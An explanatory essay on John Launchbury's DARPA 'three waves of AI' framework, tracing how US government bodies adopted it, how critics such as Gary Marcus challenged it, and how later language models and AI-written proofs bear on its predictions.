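# John Launchbury's three waves of AI: how the framework was received and how it has held up

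## What Launchbury's three waves are

The three waves of AI are a scheme that sorts AI systems by where their knowledge comes from and what they can do with it. John Launchbury devised it at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, where he directed the Information Innovation Office from September 2015 until 2017. He is a computer scientist known for his work on the Haskell programming language, and he founded the software-assurance company Galois. In the first wave, experts write knowledge down as rules. In the second, systems learn statistical patterns from data. In the third, which he described as only beginning, systems would build explanatory models of the world and reason with them.

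Launchbury began giving talks on the waves in 2015. In the abstract of a later lecture, Galois' *John Launchbury*, he says he wanted a framework for the burst of machine-learning results then arriving and a way to put his DARPA office's research portfolio in context. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report from the audit office of the US Congress, cites a document of his dated 3 October 2016. DARPA followed with a video, and Lifeboat Foundation's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* carried the agency's announcement of it on 22 February 2017. The fullest written version is Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, an article published under Launchbury's own name in March 2017.

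### The waves and their ratings

DARPA treated intelligence as an ability to process information and split it into four parts. Arati Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as the agency's director, defined them: perceiving means taking in rich and subtle information, learning happens within an environment, abstracting creates new meanings, and reasoning serves to plan and decide. Launchbury rated each wave on all four. In words, his ratings come to this:

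| Wave | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: handcrafted knowledge | Poor | None | None | Strong, in a narrow domain |
| Second: statistical learning | Strong | Strong | Nothing new | Minimal |
| Third: contextual adaptation (expected) | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong |

Tax software is Launchbury's standard example of the first wave. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to the facts of one person's return. It reasons well about those facts, but it can interpret almost nothing from the outside world beyond a wage form, and it doesn't improve with use. Launchbury put logistics schedulers and chess programs in the same group.

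First-wave systems did badly outdoors. Launchbury illustrated this with two desert races that DARPA held for driverless cars, over a course of about 150 miles in California and Nevada. In 2004 no car finished, and none got further than eight miles. The vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape ahead was a shadow or a rock. According to Prabhakar's slides, the vehicles also followed their satellite-navigation waypoints very accurately, but either missed obstacles or "hallucinated" them. In 2005 five cars completed the course. Launchbury credits machine learning and, more broadly, probabilistic ways of handling information. In Prabhakar's version, a probabilistic algorithm interpreted the large volume of sensor data to learn the terrain and map out the best surface to drive on. The teams had also had another year to improve everything else on their vehicles, so although the races illustrate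 Launchbury's point well, they are weak evidence of how much the probabilistic methods contributed.

The second wave covers systems such as voice and face recognition. Engineers choose a statistical model for a particular problem, often a neural network, and fit it to a large body of data. Training a neural network adjusts the numbers inside its layered calculation. Launchbury stressed that such systems don't simply learn by themselves, since setting them up takes a great deal of human effort.

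In the third wave, which Launchbury calls contextual adaptation, a system builds a model of a situation and uses it to perceive, learn, reason and explain. One system he sketches reads handwriting using a model of how the hand forms each character. Even for this wave, he suggested only that a system might start to do some abstraction. A reader commenting on Interweave Consulting's *DARPA three waves of AI* (2017) noticed that the slide was "lukewarm" on the point, and another comment there complained that the presentation never defined abstraction well. That complaint seems fair, and abstraction is the hardest of the four ratings to check. Launchbury's article describes it once as applying knowledge from one level at a higher one, and later as carrying knowledge from one domain into another. Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017),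 a summary of the video, explains it as adapting to new situations and understanding context.

### Why neural networks work, in Launchbury's account

Launchbury's explanation of how second-wave systems work closely resembles one that the researcher Chris Olah had published three years earlier in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). Olah's version includes the mathematics, which Launchbury left out.

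desigeek's *DARPA's perspective on AI* (2017), a walk through the slides, uses the example of a small grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28. If the brightness of each pixel is written as a number, the image becomes a list of 784 numbers, or a single point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static. The points that look like a handwritten 2 clump together on a much thinner surface within it, called a manifold. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data such as photographs and speech generally gather in clumps like this. To tell a 2 from a 3, a system has to separate the two clumps, which wind around each other in the raw space.

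A neural network separates clumps of data by deforming the space they lie in, which Launchbury called "stretching and squashing". In Olah's worked example, each layer computes tanh(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming point. The matrix *W* stretches and turns the space, the vector *b* shifts it, and tanh squashes every coordinate to between −1 and 1. The result goes to the next layer, which does the same with its own *W* and *b*. Launchbury said that after perhaps twenty layers, the clumps are far enough apart for a flat boundary to divide them. He called the network "spreadsheets on steroids" because each cell calculates from the cells before it.

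The numbers in *W* and *b* start out random, so the first answers are wrong. Training compares each answer with the right one, then works backwards through the layers, adjusting the numbers so that the answer would have been slightly better. It then repeats this with the next example. Launchbury spoke of 50,000 or 100,000 such corrections.

Olah's post also shows a limit of this picture. A layer of this kind can bend space but never cut or fold it, provided it has as many outputs as inputs and *W* is invertible. Suppose one class of points fills a disc of radius 1/3 and the other fills a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1. A network with only two units in each layer can't make the two classes separable by a straight line, however many layers it has, because the disc stays surrounded. With a third unit, the network has an extra dimension and can separate them easily.

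Eleven years after giving his own version of this explanation, Olah was lukewarm about it. In a 2025 online discussion, *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, he wrote that he had made little progress with topology after a decade of trying. He had done better by treating concepts as directions inside a network and tracing the circuits that connect them. Curved shapes have since returned to favour. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, collects evidence that language models represent the months of the year as a loop and the years of history as a smooth curve. These shapes keep categories apart and also preserve how the things they represent relate to one another, so January sits near December and far from July. Launchbury's simplified picture accounts for how a network sorts its inputs, but it does not show that a network cannot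 reason. For that claim, he relied on examples of mistakes made by the systems of the day.

### His conclusion, and the claims that can be checked

Launchbury described the first wave, handcrafted knowledge, as "still hot", even though the second, statistical learning, was by then mainstream. He pointed to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which first-wave programs had studied computer code and found its vulnerabilities. But he said the two waves "by themselves are not going to be sufficient". He thought researchers needed to bring them together, and he expected the third wave to come out of that work.

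His case rests on five claims about second-wave systems, each definite enough to test against later ones:

- They have minimal ability to reason, and are worse at it than first-wave systems.
- They bring no new ability to take knowledge from one domain and apply it in another.
- They need vast amounts of training data. Handwriting recognition takes 50,000 to 100,000 examples, where a child may need one or two.
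- They cannot explain a decision, beyond reporting that one answer came out with the highest probability.
- They are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable": right again and again, and then bizarrely wrong.

Launchbury supported the last of these with a misread photograph, a doctored picture of a panda and a chatbot that became offensive. He gave no date for the third wave, saying only that there was still "a whole lot of work" to do. His forecast is therefore hard to test on timing, but easier to test on method, because he predicted that the missing abilities would need a different kind of model from the second wave's.

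### Eras or methods?

The word "wave" suggests a period of history, and many people have read it that way. In a 2018 presentation, *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, DARPA's Peter Highnam dated handcrafted knowledge to the 1960s through the 1980s and machine learning to the 1990s onwards. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) calls the scheme a "chronological taxonomy", but says the first wave dominated until about 2010 and the second arrived around 2012, some twenty years later than Highnam's date. The paper also counts Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a first-wave success, whereas GAO lists it among approaches that depend heavily on machine learning.

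Launchbury's own usage makes more sense if the waves are read as methods. He praised a first-wave success from the year before his article, and Opus Research took from the video that systems of both kinds exist side by side, with neither better for every purpose. Reading the waves as methods requires a criterion for telling them apart. A researcher who co-founded the AI company Cogitai and had heard Launchbury speak gave one on the Reinforcement Learning blog in September 2016. A system belonged to the first wave if experts wrote down much of its knowledge. The researcher was somewhat surprised to find the division useful.

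That test puts probabilistic planning in the first wave, because experts write the simplified model of the world that the planning algorithm uses to work out what to do. Yet DARPA's slides list "poor handling of uncertainty" as a mark of the first wave, and probabilistic planners are designed to handle uncertainty. Launchbury's account of the 2005 race has the same problem, because he credits learning and probability together, although a system can have either without the other. The blogger conceded that the boundaries were perhaps not all that sharp. The blogger also replaced the third wave with "continual learning", and disclosed that this was Cogitai's own line of business.

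AlphaGo is harder to classify. Both Prabhakar and the Cogitai co-founder placed this Google DeepMind program, which beat human champions at the board game Go in 2016, in the second wave. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), the paper that introduced it, describes value networks, which evaluate positions, and policy networks, which select moves. Both are neural networks trained on expert human games and games of self-play. AlphaGo combines them with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling possible sequences of moves and countermoves and accumulating the results in a branching tree.

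Programmers wrote that search procedure. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) states that AlphaGo "is not a single machine learning system". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point about its successors in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), arguing that they are hybrids because people built in the tree search and the systems did not learn it from data. The second-wave label still has some merit. According to the AlphaGo paper, the networks played as well as the best tree-search programs of the time without any lookahead, so learning supplied a good deal of the strength.

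Hybrids of this sort are common. In a classification described in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), the computer scientist Henry Kautz gave them their own class, with AlphaGo as the example. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) also puts most robots and autonomous vehicles in that class. If so, the desert racers of 2005 probably belong there, since they combined learned perception with an existing ability to follow programmed waypoints. Launchbury's showpiece for the second wave would then combine the first two waves.

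Launchbury also treated combining the first two waves' methods and achieving contextual adaptation as one thing, but AlphaGo did the first without the second. It had joined handwritten search to learned networks before Launchbury called for bringing the waves together in his 2017 article, yet it can't explain its moves and plays only Go. His first two waves are defined by how a machine gets its knowledge, while the third is defined mostly by what the machine can do. A system that learned from data alone and then reasoned, explained itself and coped with unfamiliar situations would therefore fit the second wave by how it was built and the third by its abilities. The 2017 article contains no rule for deciding such a case.

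*Third Wave AI?*, a July 2018 post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, objected more bluntly. It complained that the first wave "smooshes together a messy history of some very different approaches" and called the whole framework "a bit of a rhetorical trick". Leaving out the dead ends and periods of disillusion makes a third wave look inevitable, so people ask when it will come and who will build it, but not whether it will come at all. This objection weakens the waves as a history of AI more than as a rough classification of methods, because the contrast between knowledge that people write and knowledge that machines learn is real, even if many systems use both.

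Comparing the scheme with later AI requires three more terms. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on one, and its arrival prompted Launchbury to return to his waves eight years after the first talks. *Concepts is All You Need* (2023) and Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) both put such models in the second wave. Scaling means improving neural networks mainly by adding computation, data and size, without a new kind of design. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of Launchbury's old office, described the hope behind scaling, which is that a model would have to build an underlying model of the world to get better and better at predicting the next fragment of text.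 Turek doubted that this alone would reach human-level intelligence. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. Kautz's classification includes AlphaGo in this category, and some researchers call the approach the third wave, though Launchbury's definition requires more than the combination.

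## How US government and defence bodies used the framework

Launchbury's waves entered national policy through a task force he sat on. In June 2016 a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, ordered a plan for AI research. An interagency task force, with Launchbury as DARPA's member, wrote the plan, which the council issued as *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). It is dated 13 October, ten days later than the Launchbury document that GAO later cited.

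The task force used the waves to tell the history of AI. It placed the rule-based systems of the first wave mainly in the 1980s and dated the second wave from the 2000s to the present. It said the field was in the early stages of a "possible third wave" of "explanatory and general AI technologies". General AI means a system that works well across many kinds of mental task rather than just one.

The explanatory part is recognisably Launchbury's, but general AI is a large addition. He had asked only for some abstraction, and his handwriting reader did not need to be able to do any other task. According to the same plan, most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away. "Third wave" now covered both a research programme that was just starting and a goal that might take a generation to reach, and later documents emphasised one or the other.

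After the history, the task force lists research priorities, which it chose partly because industry was unlikely to pay for them. They include general-purpose AI and systems that learn and explain themselves more as people do. The task force pointed out that a master Go player has played a few thousand games, while a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo needed to train.

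A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a short briefing for members of Congress, repeated the history with much the same dates. It credited DARPA with the scheme but dropped the word "possible", stating that the third wave "will focus" on contextual adaptation, "moving towards general AI". A few lines earlier, it reported that most analysts thought general AI unlikely for decades.

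GAO used the waves in its March 2018 report to the House science committee, which grew out of a two-day forum with 21 experts. It noted that AI had no universally accepted definition and went through several, including a textbook's four-way split between machines that think or act rationally and machines that think or act like people. It then offered the waves, which it credited to Launchbury, as another way to understand the subject. This was probably a good choice for legislators, since the waves' examples, such as tax software and voice recognition, are easier to picture than a "rational agent". GAO also gave more prominence to explanation, and went straight from the third wave to DARPA's programme on explainable AI.

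### The ship in two waves

GAO's example of third-wave AI was a ship that can sail for a few months at a time without human intervention, sensing other ships, navigating sea lanes and carrying out its tasks. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, repeated the example in testimony to two House subcommittees on 26 June 2018. But Launchbury presented that ship as an application of second-wave technology in his 2017 article.

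GAO cited no source for the example, so it is hard to tell whether its staff misread Launchbury or disagreed with him. Either way, the ship belongs in the second wave by GAO's own criteria. The report puts self-driving cars in that wave. They sense other traffic, keep to their lane and complete a journey, and the ship does much the same at sea for longer. GAO says third-wave systems must be capable of abstraction and explanation, but its description of the ship mentions neither.

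The mistake was easy to make, because a ship that operates on its own for months seems to adapt to its context. Neither Launchbury nor GAO had specified how unfamiliar a situation a third-wave system must handle, or what its explanations must contain, so there was no clear basis for ruling the ship out. Either third-wave AI already existed in the form of this ship, or GAO had no example of it.

In its next statement, a blog post on 29 August 2019, GAO described third-wave AI as technology with "broad reasoning abilities" and called it "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future". Seventeen months earlier, GAO had told Congress, citing Launchbury, that the third wave was just beginning.

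GAO probably changed what it meant by "third wave" more than it changed its view of the technology. In 2018 it had distinguished the third wave from general AI, which it said some observers expected to take decades. The 2019 post treats the third wave as something close to general AI, as the 2016 plan had. The post is therefore a poor guide to Launchbury's own forecast, which was more hopeful but less ambitious.

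### AI Next

On 7 September 2018 DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced a campaign called AI Next, using the waves as part of the case for spending. DARPA (2018) described a third wave of "contextual adaptation" that would overcome the weaknesses of the first two. Walker criticised existing systems because their training had to cover every eventuality, which he called costly and ultimately impossible.

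DARPA said it would spend more than $2 billion over several years on "new and existing programs", so not all of the money was new, and not all of it was for the third wave. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* reported that Walker, at the launch, described a five-year plan of "almost" $2 billion that included all of the agency's AI investments. At the time DARPA had more than 20 programmes trying to advance AI itself and more than 60 applying it to something else. Neither account divides the total between old and new work, or between waves.

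DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, the programme's web page, groups the research under five headings:

- New capabilities, which included automating Pentagon paperwork. The launch announcement spoke of vetting a security clearance in a week and accrediting a software system in a day.
- Robust AI, meaning research into how AI systems fail, so that the military can rely on them in the field.
- Adversarial AI, which deals with doctored inputs, corrupted training data and cyberattacks on the software.
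- High-performance AI, which aims for faster hardware, lower power use and less labelled data.
- Next-generation AI, meaning systems that can explain their actions and reason with common sense.

Only the last is plainly third-wave research in Launchbury's sense. The agency's deputy director acknowledged this mix when he testified to a Senate armed services subcommittee on 12 March 2019. Highnam (2019) wrote in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the campaign would provide firmer foundations for second-wave technology, apply that technology "aggressively", and explore the third wave.

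Highnam argued for going further largely because experts take too long to write the rules for a first-wave system, and collecting, labelling and checking the data for a second-wave one is prohibitively expensive. He also linked the waves to international competition, which was not essential to Launchbury's scheme. He told the senators that most research spending around the world was going into the second wave, while DARPA was both making that technology more robust for military use and pursuing the third.

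The testimony is more useful on what third-wave research would involve. The Lifelong Learning Machines programme looked for ways to let a system learn on the job without "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. Machine Common Sense, which had started in October 2018, took two approaches. In the first, researchers would build models that learn about objects, places and the intentions of others from experience, as very young children do. DARPA would then compare the models with milestones from developmental psychology at three levels: predicting what should happen, learning from experience and solving problems. In the second, researchers would build a store of common-sense knowledge from the web and test it with crowdsourced questions from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

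These tests gave part of the third wave the thresholds it had lacked, but left the method fairly open. Highnam expected the web-reading team to combine hand-built knowledge with machine learning and crowdsourcing, and he listed deep learning among the fields the programme would draw on. A second-wave system that passed the tests would have met DARPA's target for common sense, even though Launchbury had predicted that a different kind of model would be needed.

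### Limits as a reason for funding

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, are much more critical of how the Pentagon argues for AI research. They narrowed 46,175 federal grant solicitations to 7,187 Department of Defense documents issued between late 2007 and late 2023, then used search and clustering tools to choose some for close reading. In three long-running basic-research programmes, they found a recurring argument that they call the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise what a method has achieved, then name a shortcoming that prevents realistic use and give it as the reason for another round of research.

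A 2021 solicitation, for example, credited reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go. It then questioned whether the method would work on practical problems. The researchers read DARPA's battlefield-related calls separately and saw the same pattern of praise followed by doubt. In a 2022 call for neuro-symbolic research, DARPA wrote that high levels of autonomy "remain elusive" because of the limits of machine learning.

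Widder and colleagues' description fits the three-wave scheme well, though they don't discuss the waves themselves. In the scheme, each wave succeeds, runs into its limits and so creates the need for the next. Launchbury devised the waves partly to explain his office's research portfolio, and Highnam presented them to the senators who oversee DARPA along with an account of the agency's spending. That purpose probably shaped the story to some extent.

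DARPA could fairly reply that finding out what doesn't work is a research agency's job. At the AI Next launch, Walker said the agency takes on problems that are too risky for industry or offer it too little short-term return. A weakness can be real even if the person who points it out wants money to fix it. Widder and colleagues also say they are less concerned with anyone's intent than with how military obstacles become research problems. Their own evidence includes officials who were not selling anything. In 2017 and 2018, these officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility" in solicitations for basic-research programmes, and several solicitations barred applicants from using it.

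The reply is convincing about the weaknesses themselves, which can be checked by testing the systems. It is less convincing as a defence of the third wave as a funding goal. DARPA's announcement of AI Next gave no criterion for deciding that the third wave had arrived, and GAO's changing descriptions show how much the goal could shift. An agency with such a goal can always report both progress and a need for more.

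### What DARPA calls its AI work now

By 2023 DARPA was organising its AI research around trustworthiness instead of the three waves. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, then director of Launchbury's old office, described a new initiative without mentioning the waves. About 200 people had attended two workshops and narrowed some 800 ideas down to 35. Fisher complained mainly that current AI "struggles with being trustworthy" and that researchers struggle to understand why it works in some cases.

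However, DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the initiative's web page, still refers to pushing beyond "second-wave machine learning techniques" towards contextual reasoning, and it links to talks from as late as March 2024. By then roughly 70% of the agency's programmes used AI. Forecast International, an outside analyst, also used the framework in July 2025 to explain DARPA's neuro-symbolic programme. That programme's budget for fiscal 2025 was $19 million, which suggests how small a single third-wave project can be compared with the $2 billion headline figure.

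In November 2025, Launchbury's former office at DARPA issued a general call for research ideas that proposed using "formal methods and third-wave AI" to make complex software easier to understand, build and repair. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as it should. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence (AI)* repeated the wording in its report on the call. The call's AI section, by contrast, is about "trustworthy" systems that operate competently, deal appropriately with people and behave ethically. DARPA had been trying to invent third-wave AI, but in this call it seems to be more of a tool that software researchers could use.

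That call closed on 23 June 2026, according to DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2026). A month earlier, DARPA (2026) had renamed the office the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name from the agency's early decades. DARPA doesn't mention waves in the aims of the replacement call, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*. For AI, the office wants systems that use far less energy, that come with assurances about their behaviour and that soldiers can understand. It also wants to reduce the risk that machines act against human interests.

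DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announced the agency's joint programme with the National Science Foundation on 1 June, also does not mention the three waves. The programme sets university teams 15 research challenges in three areas: making AI systems understandable, keeping them under control and protecting them from deliberate attack. Most of these concerns are similar to Launchbury's, but the argument for public money has changed. DARPA now describes commercial AI as advancing at "a breathtaking pace" and asks researchers to work on the national security problems that companies neglect. It does not suggest that they must first invent a new kind of AI.

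## Whether reasoning needed a third wave: Gary Marcus, neuro-symbolic AI and scaling

Launchbury's clearest example of a third-wave system was the handwriting reader he described in his Technica Curiosa article. It has one model of how the hand draws a four and another of how it draws a nine. It compares a new squiggle with what each model would produce and picks the closer match. Because the system already models how hands form characters, it could learn a new character from an example or two.

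Launchbury named no source, but his description closely matches work by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015), *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Their system treats each character as a short program for drawing it. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from small standard movements, and fixes where each one starts in relation to the others. Running the program twice gives two slightly different drawings, much as a person's hand would. When the system sees a single image of a new character, it searches for the programs that best explain it, using Bayes' rule:

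P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

The first term on the right measures how well a program reproduces the image, and the second measures how plausible the program is as a way of drawing a character. To recognise a later drawing, the system finds the character whose program is most likely to produce it.

Lake and colleagues gave the system one example each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, then asked it to match new drawings to them. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for a neural network designed for this kind of comparison.

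The researchers built the idea of strokes into the system, and it had learned which movements are common from drawings in 30 other alphabets. But the neural network had trained on those alphabets too, and it also saw only one example of each new character, so the fair comparison is between the system's 3.3% error rate and the network's 8.0%. Launchbury's comparison of one example with 50,000 was between a system with relevant experience and one that starts from nothing. The built-in model of drawing did help, but by much less than his figures suggest.

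### Marcus's argument for hybrids

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who called AlphaGo's successors hybrids, made a much broader case against relying on neural networks alone. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of the technique, starting with its need for large amounts of data, and cited Lake's work as evidence that people learn more efficiently. Researchers were arguing about the paper on Twitter within 72 hours, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a research programme based on these criticisms.

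Marcus's argument starts from the premise that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. In 1997 he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, f(*x*) = *x*, using only even numbers as examples. They could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but when he gave them 15 (1111), they answered 14 (1110). Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the last output unit had never had to produce a 1. A person sees that the rule treats every digit alike, but these networks could not apply what they had learned about one digit to another. Adding units or layers made no difference.

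Marcus found the same weakness in much larger systems. One played the video game Breakout well but failed when researchers moved the paddle up or down the screen. When researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading comprehension test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

His second premise is that symbols solve this problem. A computer program can define *y* = *x* + 2 for every number, including numbers it has never processed. Marcus called such operations, which apply to variables rather than particular examples, the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably. But they don't explain how a machine could learn, so he wanted to keep neural networks and add symbols to them.

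A robust system would also need general knowledge, much of it about causes. Anyone who knows that a broken bottle leaks can apply this to bottles of any size or colour. Marcus thought that machines should start with some of this knowledge, such as a basic framework for space, time and causality, and learn the rest. Finally, they would need what he called cognitive models, which keep track of particular people and things as they change. He gave GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined. GPT-2's continuation put the number of frogs at seventeen. Marcus blamed this on the lack of any running record of the frogs on the log.

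Marcus didn't think symbols alone would be enough. Engineers had spent thousands of person-years entering common sense by hand into a system called CYC. It could draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the plot into logic. He concluded that robust AI would need a hybrid of learning and symbols, although even that might not be enough.

Much of this resembles Launchbury's case, including the complaints about data, transfer and bizarre mistakes and the call to combine older methods with newer ones. Marcus doesn't cite Launchbury in the 2018 paper or mention him when setting out his 2020 programme.

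Launchbury was vaguer than Marcus about how the third wave would work. He didn't say that it must manipulate symbols or start with a framework for causality, and he expected systems to learn over time how to structure their models. Marcus's version is a more useful guide to building a system and is easier to prove wrong.

Marcus's argument is weakest where it moves from "the only known solution" to "a prerequisite". He presented this step as a conjecture, and he accepted that a neural network might come to manipulate symbols internally without its designers intending it, which he would count as a victory for symbols as well as for neural networks. He was therefore claiming both that engineers have to build the symbolic machinery in and that any robust system must contain such machinery somewhere, even if it got there through training. Good enough results from an ordinary neural network would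 refute the first claim, but to test the second, researchers would have to look inside the network for parts that function as variables.

Marcus quotes what is probably the best reply, from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people perform, but by very different means from classical AI, while keeping the ability to learn and handle uncertainty.

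### Four other meanings of "third wave"

Other researchers used "third wave" for programmes that differ from Launchbury's and from one another. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb use it for the combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. They argue that learning and logic have complementary strengths. A system can learn from a single example that something exists, but to learn from data that a statement holds for every *x*, it would have to see every case or jump to a conclusion. Logic handles such universal statements easily once it has them. They therefore propose training a network on data, extracting symbolic descriptions from it, and using those descriptions for the harder reasoning.

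Sheth and Thirunarayan (2021), in *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI*, credit DARPA with the scheme and describe the third wave as a return of explicit knowledge. In their design, neural networks recognise things and the relations between them, and a separate system reasons over a graph of those facts. They worry that a network that seems to distinguish wolves from dogs may only be detecting snow in the background. They also ask why a machine should rediscover from data what people have already written down and checked.

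Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović disagree with both. In *Concepts is All You Need*, they say that the third wave is a cognitive architecture, a single system that integrates memory, learning, reasoning and control and keeps learning while in use, rather than "just a mashup" of the first two waves. In August 2023 they gave three systems 419 simple statements, then asked 737 questions about those statements. Aigo, a system from Voss's own company, scored 89%, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored under 1%.

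This is weak evidence for a new wave. The test rewards storing and retrieving facts, which Aigo's database does best, and the version of GPT-4 in the test could take in only about 8,000 tokens, or fragments of text, at a time. Their more lasting objection is that a conversation doesn't change a language model's trained network. Whatever the model picks up from a prompt is lost when the prompt is gone, unless another system stores it.

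Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, uses a separate scheme whose third wave began in the 2010s and includes deep learning and language models. Xu says that this wave has achieved broad generalisation but suffers from fragility, dependence on data and a lack of interpretability. Launchbury gave much the same faults as reasons for moving beyond the second wave. The third wave has therefore arrived by Xu's definition but not by Voss's, even if Xu and Voss agree about what every existing system can do.

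### The bitter lesson and GPT-3

The main alternative to all these programmes except Xu's was to keep scaling neural networks. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the classic argument for this approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power, namely search and learning, had beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

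Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, came from closed domains. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, unlike holding a conversation or improvising a repair on a damaged spacecraft. Marcus wrote that sheer computing power had always given patchy results in open-ended domains. He cited Google's chatbot Meena, which was trained on nearly ten times as much text as GPT-2 but named the same band when asked for its favourite and then its least favourite.

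Three months later, OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 kept much of GPT-2's design but was more than 100 times larger. Tom Brown and colleagues (2020) found that it could often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the trained network. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a user could type a few English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern.

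This met one of Marcus's challenges fairly directly. In 2018 he had written that deep learning lacked a way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", an invented word for a sister over 10 but under 21. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use them in sentences, which it generally did well. The test was small and informal, and using a word in a sentence is easier than working out which of one's relatives it applies to.

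GPT-3's arithmetic results were more favourable to Marcus. After seeing some worked examples, it got every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones. A system that had learned the rule for carrying digits would not become so much less accurate as the numbers got longer. As in the handwriting experiment, a few examples were enough only after an enormous amount of earlier training. Even so, in-context learning weakened Launchbury's claim about data, because by 2020 a second-wave system no longer needed tens of thousands of examples for each new task.

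In the abstract of his 2023 talk, which Galois published, Launchbury says of ChatGPT and similar systems that "many crazy claims are made about them". He does not place them in a wave or revise his forecast there, so the abstract gives little evidence of whether he thought they had made his forecast out of date.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence about reasoning than GPT-3's sums. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which take less insight than general proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

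One of the new results is a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids have many more terms, but a shortcut computes the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with versions for the proof checker Lean.

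This goes well beyond the "minimal" reasoning that Launchbury attributed to the second wave. A proof that no shortcut exists has to rule out infinitely many possible methods, so a system can't produce one by collecting examples. The claim that no shortcut exists is a universal statement, the kind that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb thought would be hard for neural networks to learn.

However, Lean is a rule-based program that checks every step of a formal proof, which makes it first-wave technology by Launchbury's definition. A language model whose proof Lean has verified could therefore count as either a hybrid or a second-wave system using a tool.

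Kautz's classification, as *Neurosymbolic AI* describes it, covers almost every version of this arrangement. In Type 2, a neural network works with a symbolic problem solver, as in AlphaGo. In Type 3, a network exchanges inputs and outputs with a symbolic system that does a complementary job, which seems to fit Lean best. Training the model on formal proofs might add an element of Type 4, in which the training set includes symbolic knowledge. But Type 1 is ordinary deep learning with symbols, such as words, as inputs and outputs. By that standard, a language model is neuro-symbolic even without Lean, so the label does not distinguish Marcus's proposal from Sutton's.

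A more informative test is to ask what the system could do without its symbolic part. Marcus discusses an OpenAI robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the fingers. Without the algorithm, the robot would have had no plan for solving the cube, so the symbolic part did the reasoning. Without Lean, a language model could still write a proof, but people would have more reason to doubt it.

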